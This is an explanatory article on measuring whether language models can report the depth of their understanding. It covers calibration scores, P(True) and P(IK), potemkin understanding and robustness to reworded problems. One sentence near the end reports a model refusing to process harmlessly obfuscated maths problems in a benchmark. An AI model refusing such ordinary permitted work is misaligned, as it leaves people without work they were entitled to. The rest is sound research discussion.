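# Can language models report how deeply they understand a topic?

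## Why a fluent, correct answer does not show depth

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one partly at random, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust them to make the output useful in conversation (post-training). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. Because tokens are picked partly at random, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

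Pretraining rewards fluency most directly, and correctness follows only where the training text gives the model enough information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued on statistical grounds that errors should be expected even when the training text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and the wording of its answers will not show which ones. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

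Depth is harder to see than error because a shallow answer and a deep one can use the same words. When asked why ice floats, a model may give the textbook explanation that water expands as it freezes. That could be fluent recall, a well-worded answer that depends on its training data having included the same or nearly the same material. Or the model might also be able to work out that solid wax sinks in melted wax because wax shrinks as it sets. Depth of grasp here means how far success on a question carries over to rewordings, altered cases, applications and related questions. A variant is a changed form of the question that someone who understood the original could still answer, and robustness is the share of variants a model answers correctly.

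Some correct answers rely on familiarity. *VeRA* (2026) compared 16 models' scores on well-known mathematics problems with their scores on versions that changed the numbers but kept the same computation. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, scores fell about twice as far for the 2024 paper as for the 2025 one: 12.8 points against 6.9 when one model constructed the variants, and 15.1 against 6.3 when another did. Scores fell only about 1.2 points on a benchmark that is at least as hard but much less widely used, so the new numbers alone are unlikely to explain the AIME results. Familiar problems do not always produce this drop, though. On GSM8K, a widely circulated set of school word problems, the average score barely moved, from 94.85% to 95.20%, so the models could solve those problems even with new numbers.

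When a person performs well on one task, we can usually infer that they have related abilities. Someone who can explain a disease can normally also predict its course and spot an odd case. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that this inference is risky for language models, because their outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. In their example, a doctor consults a model about a patient because the case is unusual. The model scores 95% on a diagnosis benchmark, but that score does not show whether it can handle this case. Queloz and Beckmann grant that human minds are also patchworks, but reply that in people the relevant abilities occur together reliably enough for the inference to work in practice. They do not estimate how often it fails in models, which is an empirical question.

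Philosophers have not agreed on a single test of understanding. They have variously identified it with grasping what would happen if something were changed, succeeding across variations of a task, giving answers that are consistent with one another, and compressing many cases into a rule. Robustness is closest to the second of these. A robustness score can be interpreted only alongside the variants used to produce it.

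### Scoring a stated probability

Someone has to be able to score a model's report on itself. The simplest kind of self-report is stated confidence, where the model writes how certain it is, either as a probability or in words. Three measures recur in the research, and they reward different things.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Researchers often summarise miscalibration as expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence. If seven of ten answers marked 0.9 are correct, the gap in that band is 0.2.

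The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Stating 0.8 gives a score of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while stating 0.5 always gives 0.25. A model minimises its expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right.

AUC (AUROC in many papers) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two correct answers and 0.7 and 0.3 to two wrong ones. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Halving every probability would not change the AUC but could make the calibration much worse.

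A model can be useful for ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them even when its stated probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 problems left after an audit, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 0.5 every time. Yet its AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.714, and the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher included four of the nine it settled. The AUC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and it excludes the problems the model discarded for rating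 below 0.5. A mathematician could still reasonably have used the ratings to choose which problem to try next, but not to estimate how many the model would settle.

Good accuracy doesn't guarantee a good confidence score either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The best Brier score was 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the worst was 0.367. Picking at random and stating a confidence of 0.25 earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, some of them with reasonable accuracy, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a different failure. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Confidence that varies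 so little can't do much to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, even if its average matches the model's accuracy. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating confidence into three families: those that use token probabilities, those that compare repeated answers, and those that ask the model how confident it is.

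A token score measures how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, a common length-adjusted score is their geometric mean, 0.6. The score applies to one particular wording, and a model quite sure of the first American president may still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. Over 20 pairings of model and dataset, the average AUC of the token score was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence for the same answers scored 0.702, so on average it ranked answers better than the token score after a bare question and worse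 than the token score after the original prompt. Some papers do not report which preceding text they used.

Repeated sampling needs no access to the probabilities. If a model gives the same answer in eight of ten samples, its self-consistency is 0.8. The rationale in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) is that a confident model should give stable answers. But a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. All ten samples draw on the same stored knowledge and prompt, which is why *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns against treating their agreement as independent evidence of correctness.

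Asking a model how deeply it understands a topic is the easiest method and often the only one available to outsiders, since companies tend not to release token probabilities or internal activity. But the reply is more generated text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers models state in their benchmark may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt.

Researchers also compare a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, which they usually estimate from self-consistency. Agreement between the two is called faithful calibration. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this from ordinary calibration. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten and states 0.99 confidence is faithful to its internal confidence but badly calibrated.

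### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, most of which were only pretrained. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. So the models could weigh listed options against each other, which is a weaker ability than judging each one on its own.

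Kadavath and colleagues had language models judge their own answers one at a time. After a model answered an open question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further on short-answer tasks. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size.

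Unlike P(True), which rates an existing answer, P(IK), for "I know", estimates before the model answers a question how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers added an extra output to the model for this estimate, then trained the whole model on its own record of right and wrong answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on held-out questions from TriviaQA, the trivia collection used for training. The researchers then tested it on tasks it had not been trained on, and compared it with a second version trained on every task except GSM8K.

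| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUC / Brier | Trained on all but GSM8K: AUC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic problems by its chance of solving them even better than it ranked trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse because the probabilities themselves were less accurate. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always guessing 0.5 (lower is better). The GSM8K Brier scores make its predictions look better than they were, since the model failed most of those problems and low guesses were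 usually close to right.

When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall placed before the question, the figure rose to 78%, although training had included no such articles. P(IK) depended on whether the model could get the answer, from memory or from the page. Kadavath and colleagues also raised the concern that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general and nothing about itself. To test this, they trained two models with different pretraining data and looked only at trivia questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore reflected something specific to each model,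 but the gaps of around six points are small.

The more important limit for measuring depth is the training target. All 30 attempts answered one question in one wording, so a model that had memorised the answer to that wording could get a P(IK) near 1. Luck can also raise the figure. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", where a model picking numbers at random would seem to know the answer about three quarters of the time.

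Researchers still compare confidence before and after answering, now with models that reason at length. Confidence reported afterward is sometimes less accurate. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Working through a problem apparently made the model more confident but no better at judging whether its answer was correct. The shifts were smaller on trivia.

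### Two correct answers

Suppose a model answers two questions, A and B, correctly and states 0.95 for both. An examiner then writes 20 variants of each. The model gets 18 right for A and 9 for B, so its robustness is 0.90 on A and 0.45 on B. If the variants are independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.70 to 0.97 for A and 0.26 to 0.66 for B, so the difference is too large to put down to chance, even with only 20 variants each.

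The model's confidence is excellent when judged only on the original wording of the questions. Each answer has a Brier score of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and the stated 0.95 is just below the observed success rate of 1. But the model reports the same confidence for a question it can answer in nine out of ten forms and for one it gets wrong in most forms. Sampling the original wording again may not reveal this difference, since the model may repeat its correct answer to B every time.

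The model got 27 of the 40 variants right. We can treat its stated numbers as forecasts for all 40 and compare them with two other reports it might have given.

| Stated for A / for B | Average confidence minus share correct | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | +0.275 | 0.295 | 0.50 |
| 0.675 / 0.675 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.76 |

The middle row matters most because a model that learned to state 0.675 confidence for everything would be perfectly calibrated over these variants, yet its stated confidence would not reflect the difference between A and B. Average calibration cannot distinguish lower confidence from information about depth.

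Marking the model down for the top row would be unfair, because nobody had asked it about variants. Its 0.95 was its confidence that the answer it had just written was correct. P(True) also measures confidence in a particular answer. P(IK) measures the model's confidence that it can answer the question, but only for a single wording of that question.

A model's report can also be about the topic. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 exam subjects, without a record of their past answers. The estimates from 14 models were closer to the truth than a flat guess of 0.5. The errors varied widely. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were both right 92.8% of the time, but GPT-5.5 underestimated its accuracy by about six points on average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 68. *LADDER* also has the problem in the middle row, since a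 model can score well by repeating one overall figure for every subject when the subjects are much alike. Even a perfect subject estimate is an average, so if A and B both come from chemistry and the model correctly estimates its chemistry accuracy at 0.90, that doesn't help a student who relies on its answer to B.

That student needs a report that covers the question in any form, which here would be about 0.90 for A and 0.45 for B. What "any form" covers depends on which variants the examiner chooses. If the 20 variants of B had been light rewordings, the model might have passed nearly all of them and still failed to apply the idea to a new case.

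## Explaining a concept and applying it

To find out whether a person can apply an idea to new cases, we usually ask them to explain it instead of testing them on dozens of cases. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes this as a way of saving labour, because even without knowing someone's past performance, we can judge how reliable they will be by asking them to explain the principle or by testing them on a counterfactual or a hard case.

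A language model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. We would be surprised if one person gave all three responses. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the façades supposedly built to make empty villages look prosperous.

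### Keystone questions

The framework treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that takes any relevant piece of text and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation and 0 if it is not. Exactly one interpretation, *f\**, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations people might hold, including mistaken ones.

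Nobody can compare *f* with *f\** on every possible text. Exams work for people because *F*ₕ is small and the errors in it are predictable. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (the middle line should have 7) will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that exposes every human mistake about the concept. If a person's interpretation agrees with *f\** on every question in the keystone, that interpretation must be *f\**.

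Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any three-line poem. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone question, because both groups will say yes and only people who understand the concept will say no. Now suppose a model also says no, but miscounts syllables whenever a line contains a hyphenated word. It passes the test but will still misclassify many poems. The question works well for people, but its author had no reason to guard against a mistake that people don't make.

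In this framework, a model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly while its interpretation differs from *f\**. Each text it gets wrong is a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models if models and people share the same set of possible interpretations. The exams are also valid under the weaker condition that every misunderstanding a model might have is one that people also have. If that condition fails, a high exam score still predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't justify inferring related abilities, which is the inference Queloz and Beckmann warn about.

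### Correct definitions, incorrect uses

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for such misunderstandings, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used the definition of a concept as its keystone and covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct. They then tested how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

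The model used the concept in three ways. In classification, it judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met added constraints, for example an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example to make it an instance or to stop it from being one.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Range across models | Share of answers wrong | Responses collected |
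|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | 27.5% | 2,030 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% | 224 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% | 791 |

The published rates are easy to misread because only the classification rate is scaled. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error to give guessing a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Generating and editing have no such guessing rate, and their figures are unscaled error rates. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. But the critique then halves all three rates, so its error rates for generating and editing are half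 what they should be.

The averages also combine very different results across domains. Claude 3.5 made no errors when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, though that domain had only 11 concepts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. About 80% of the editing responses came from game theory, so the 0.40 for editing mostly reflects performance on payoff tables.

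### How much of the gap is about understanding

The framework rests on the claim that people who understood the concepts would not make these errors. Mancoridis and colleagues argue for this from selected examples, but their experiment did not test people. The LessWrong critic replies that students regularly memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition was never a keystone, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it has failed in a way people often do. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but that is also a guess. The models' 27.5% misclassification rate would look quite ordinary if people who could define these concepts misclassified 20% of the same examples, but not if they misclassified 2%.

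Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. We might not trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until we have seen them use it a few times. The researchers therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed would get ten further classification questions right. Enlarging the keystone helped only modestly, which is some evidence against the idea that one definition was too easy a test. But the standard is demanding if the model must get all ten questions right. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

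The labels are another weak point, especially for the psychological biases. The classification examples for these biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view was taken as the correct answer. Competent people can disagree about whether a stranger's complaint about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism", and the majority label doesn't show whether one of the three dissented. The models did worst on these biases, with an average classification error of about 35%.

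Contestable labels can't explain the whole gap, though. In game theory, economics PhD students wrote the examples, and whether a strategy is dominant can be worked out from the payoffs. The models still misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples, compared with about 27% of the literature examples.

In the generation task, a model may understand the concept but fail on an added constraint. The average failure rate was about 71% in game theory, against 16% for psychological biases, and some of the game theory prompts were intricate. One required a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. One possible constraint, a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across the two players' payoffs, looks impossible to meet, because in a symmetric game each player's payoffs must reappear as the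 other's. That constraint can have affected at most seven of the 224 responses. Still, the classification results are better evidence of whether models understand the concepts, since a yes-or-no question leaves less room for other kinds of failure.

The experiment shows that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. It doesn't show that their misunderstandings are unlike human ones, as the word "potemkin" implies. Only the first finding matters for measuring depth of understanding, and it requires no comparison with people. It does need to be tested on newer models, because all seven in the experiment date from 2024 or early 2025.

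### Models that reject their own examples

A model might misuse a concept because its interpretation is stable but wrong, or because its interpretation changes from one occasion to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether the concept applied to an instance it had written. They doubled the rate at which the answer disagreed with the model's original label, again so that guessing would score 1.

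The average score for this self-contradiction was 0.22, so the models contradicted their own answers in about 11% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance. Models trained to reason at length before answering did well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. Being more consistent didn't make R1 better at using concepts. It classified somewhat more accurately than V3 but got 52% of its edits wrong, compared with 36% for V3.

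A model can get a low score here with only a shallow grasp of the concept. If it consistently takes haikus to be 5-8-5 poems, for example, it would approve every one it wrote. A high score does show errors, because when the two responses conflict, at least one must be wrong. But it is also somewhat encouraging for self-report. If a model can reject its own bad example on a second look, it has access to information about the error that it did not use the first time. P(True), a model's rating of its own answer, relies on the same kind of second look.

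Training can also reduce the mismatch. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) notes that even frontier models may give a response high probability and then judge it incorrect. Its training method, FLORA, raised the correlation between the models' probabilities and their judgments by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the models worse at judging.

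### Is 0.62 a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues extended the self-grading idea into an automated test that needs no human labels beyond those in an ordinary benchmark. When a model answered a benchmark question correctly, they had it write five related questions and answer them. They also had it rewrite each answer to contain a subtle error, then grade both versions. On average, 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones, which they doubled to report a rate of 0.62.

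The paper describes this as a lower bound on potemkins. If the model rejects an answer it meant to be right, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and both are failures. In the paper's example, Claude correctly works out that two people are third cousins, then rejects that answer. Wrong answers that the model accepts are not counted, so the true rate could be higher but not lower.

The argument works for answers the model meant to be right, if every rejection reflects a conceptual failure. That is doubtful because the grading prompt required the reasoning to be completely correct as well as the answer. A model could reject a right answer over one careless step unrelated to the concept.

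The deliberately spoiled answers are a bigger problem. When told to introduce an error, the model may change the wording but leave the answer correct, and then, as grader, rightly accept it. The procedure counts this as a potemkin because the grader did not reject the answer, even though the model's only failure was not introducing the error.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 questions produce 200 grades, and 62 of those grades (31%) differ from what was expected, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling. If 20 of the 62 were in fact correct, because the model had failed to spoil the answers it was grading, the rate should have been 0.42. Wrong answers that the model accepted would raise the true rate again. Unless someone checks the altered answers by hand, 0.62 could be too high or too low, so calling it a "lower bound" is too strong.

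The two automated scores also rank different models as worst. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most on the first test but had the lowest and third-lowest rates on the second. Gemini 2.0 had one of the lower self-contradiction scores, 0.09, but the highest rate on the second test, 0.86. The two scores therefore can't both be good rankings of how deeply these models grasp concepts.

### Newer models and the cost of consistency

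The closest thing to a rerun on newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, in which Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They expanded the self-contradiction test to a dozen varieties and applied it to 491 concepts from existing benchmarks, but did not repeat the definition-and-use benchmark. Their scale is reversed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

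The models averaged 0.89 when asked to produce a valid example of a concept and then judge it, and 0.67 when asked to do the same with an invalid example. On the 2025 scale these scores are 0.11 and 0.33, and their mean equals the earlier overall figure of 0.22. This match doesn't prove that nothing has improved, since the concepts were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself more than any other model in the 2025 test but agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of the new tests. A model's score evidently depends a great deal on which concepts and prompts the tester picks.

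Some simple tests remained difficult. In one, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to answer it. Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.2, so GPT-5.2's result is indistinguishable from chance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether more consistent models are more reliable, using a set of medical errors that clinicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after controlling for their scores on a standard medical exam. In the fitted statistical model, a 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating an error.

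The comparison covers only ten models, and the statistical evidence is modest (*p* = 0.036 by the stricter of the two methods). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. The association across models also weakened a lot without one test, which measures whether a model endorses its own answer when the supporting reasoning is incomplete. A model that does so is consistent because it is lenient. A similar problem occurs in triage, where models tended to give broadly correct advice but leave out when to seek urgent care. A buyer choosing between models therefore can't treat a model's consistency as a sign that it has grasped the subject.

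### When the knowledge is there but goes unused

A model may fail to apply a concept because it lacks knowledge it needs or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. The difference matters for self-report, because a failure that a reminder can fix isn't a gap in knowledge.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied the gap between explaining a concept and applying it, using questions about what other people believe. For example, a story might describe a shopper picking up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, and the model would be asked whether she knows it is sour and whether she will buy it or complain. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model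 was systematically choosing the wrong behaviour.

Reminding the model of the mental state closed much of the gap without changing the model, raising its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a brief round of training on a related solved question raised it to 69.7%. When Saxena and colleagues instead put the solved question in the prompt, accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. They also caution that recovery doesn't prove the model had the knowledge all along, because some of the help supplied new information. All three of their models were small, and on one benchmark the gap was reversed for one of them.

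Reminding a model of a concept's definition does not always help the model apply it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gave models definitions of the categories they had to use. The models' explanations often improved greatly, but their classifications did not become more accurate. When deciding how two sentences relate logically, the models did best without a definition.

In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined mathematics textbook exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors. The model could usually recite the relevant definition. Because they started from failures, this doesn't show how often a correct definition goes with a correct solution. They then trained smaller models on quizzes tied to individual concepts, in some versions adding the definition to the prompt when every attempt had failed. One model's results on the textbook exercises improved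 by up to 9.3%, with no definition supplied during the test. Training on uses of a concept apparently helps models solve problems in a way that knowing the definition alone does not.

A model can also act well but explain its actions incorrectly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. It is largely impossible to observe what makes one compiler setting faster than another, and the models' choices succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points. When the models tuned the training settings of a machine-learning system, where the relevant signals are easier to see, their explanations succeeded more often than their choices, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases. The size of this 61-point swing is uncertain,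 since its 95% interval is about 33 to 91 points and it comes from just two domains. Still, the result makes it hard to defend scoring depth of understanding on explanations alone or on successful actions alone.

### Understanding as performance over a whole scope

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define understanding over all tasks, which avoids having to choose a few that reveal it. They point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic or magnetism. Their definition therefore starts with a scope, which is a set of questions and the probability of drawing each one. If a question is in the scope, its natural rewordings should be too. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". "I don't know" can score well as an answer to a famous open problem, but it scores badly as an answer to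 1 + 1.

A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a tiny threshold, such as one in a thousand. The second condition accounts for what is disturbing about the ABAB example. A student who averages 0.9 but occasionally claims that "cat" rhymes with "moon" would worry us more than one who makes ordinary mistakes.

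The definition doesn't assume anything about how people misunderstand things, so the missing human comparison doesn't affect it. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the scope and how to score the answers, and the Reddit posts show how contestable those decisions can be. Applying the definition also takes many questions. If a model averages 0.9 over 100 randomly drawn questions, we can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. Ruling out ridiculous answers takes far more questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing none in a 100-question session, the rate must be about 0.0005 or less. A thousand answers without a ridiculous one only show that the rate is below about 0.003. Ten thousand would be enough, but having a person grade them at $10 each would cost $100,000, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

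Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose using explanations to reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If a system explains its answer with a procedure that also covers many other questions, we can credit it with those without asking them. Suppose half the scope is multiplication and half is literature. Once the system has given a correct method for multiplying, the examiner can spend every remaining question on literature. The resulting estimate of the average score is about as precise as one based on four times as many questions drawn from the whole scope.

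This saving depends on their stated assumptions that the system used the procedure it gave and would reliably apply it to every question the procedure covers. They recognize that ordinary explanations don't justify these assumptions. In a 2023 session they reproduce, ChatGPT worked out step by step which of two events began first, then reversed its answer when challenged and gave equally tidy steps for the new answer. The question didn't contain enough information to determine the order.

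The results of Mancoridis and colleagues show how often we would be wrong to grant the credit anyway. A correct definition of a haiku is, on its face, a procedure for classifying every poem. An examiner who accepted such definitions from the seven models, and marked their classifications as correct without asking for them, would have been wrong about 27.5% of the time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham prefer a safer kind of explanation, in which the model writes a program that produces the answer. If the examiner runs that program on the other questions, the second assumption no longer depends on the model, because the computer will apply the same steps each time.

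## Changing the wording, the related facts and the context

Most questions have no program that produces the answer, so examiners usually change the question and check whether the model still gets it right. What a right answer shows depends on the change. For example, in a school problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left? The answer is 22.

| Change | Example | What a right answer makes less likely | Other possible causes of a wrong answer |
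|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Fifty of the rolls on a baker's six trays of twelve have sold." | Dependence on the exact wording | The new wording is unclear |
| New numbers | 7 trays of 11 rolls | Recall of the answer, 22 | An arithmetic slip |
| Altered rule | Each tray holds one roll more than the last, starting from 12 | Recall of the method, 6 × 12 − 50 | The new problem is harder |
| Irrelevant addition | "Four of the rolls are small." | A habit of using every number | The detail seems to be there for a reason |
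| Related question | How many full trays do 50 rolls make? | An isolated memory | The related question needs separate knowledge |
| Misleading context | "Three classmates got 32." | An answer that gives way easily | Deference to the classmates |

### Rewording and new numbers

The best-known early tests were variations on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues released GSM1k, a set of new problems in the same style, and attributed part of the drop in models' scores to memorisation. The same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates that a computer can fill with new details. They found that adding one clause that looked relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%.

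Later models do much better on the milder changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems. Its scores for the changed problems give more weight to larger changes. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.98 on the originals and about 0.97 on both reworded versions and versions with irrelevant sentences added. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 0.89 on the originals and 0.87 on reworded versions, but only 0.68 when irrelevant sentences were added.

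The kind of irrelevant addition also matters. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (2026) found that filler without digits did no measurable harm. Filler containing a number lowered accuracy by five to seven percentage points, and a clause that seemed to bear on the problem lowered it by one and a half to two times as much. The models therefore had trouble deciding what to leave out, rather than handling the extra length.

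Frontier models from 2026 can also solve problems that are presented very oddly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems from AIME, the American school maths competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or running the text around the edge of a rectangle, and included decoding instructions where the method wasn't obvious. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two of the open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process the text, and those refusals shouldn't be counted as failures of reasoning. Even a good score may partly reflect recall, because the problems and their answers were already public and a model that decodes the text may recognise the problem.

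Changing the numbers closes off that route. Models in *VeRA* scored several points lower on AIME problems when the numbers were new, and Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that such variants of olympiad problems can systematically mislead GPT-5.2 and Gemini-Pro. Entrants in their competition must predict, from a model's behaviour and internal activity, whether its correct answer is robust. An answer counts as not robust if the model gets most of the variants wrong. By that rule, the model's answer to question A from the earlier example (robustness 0.90) is robust, and its answer to question B (0.45) is not.

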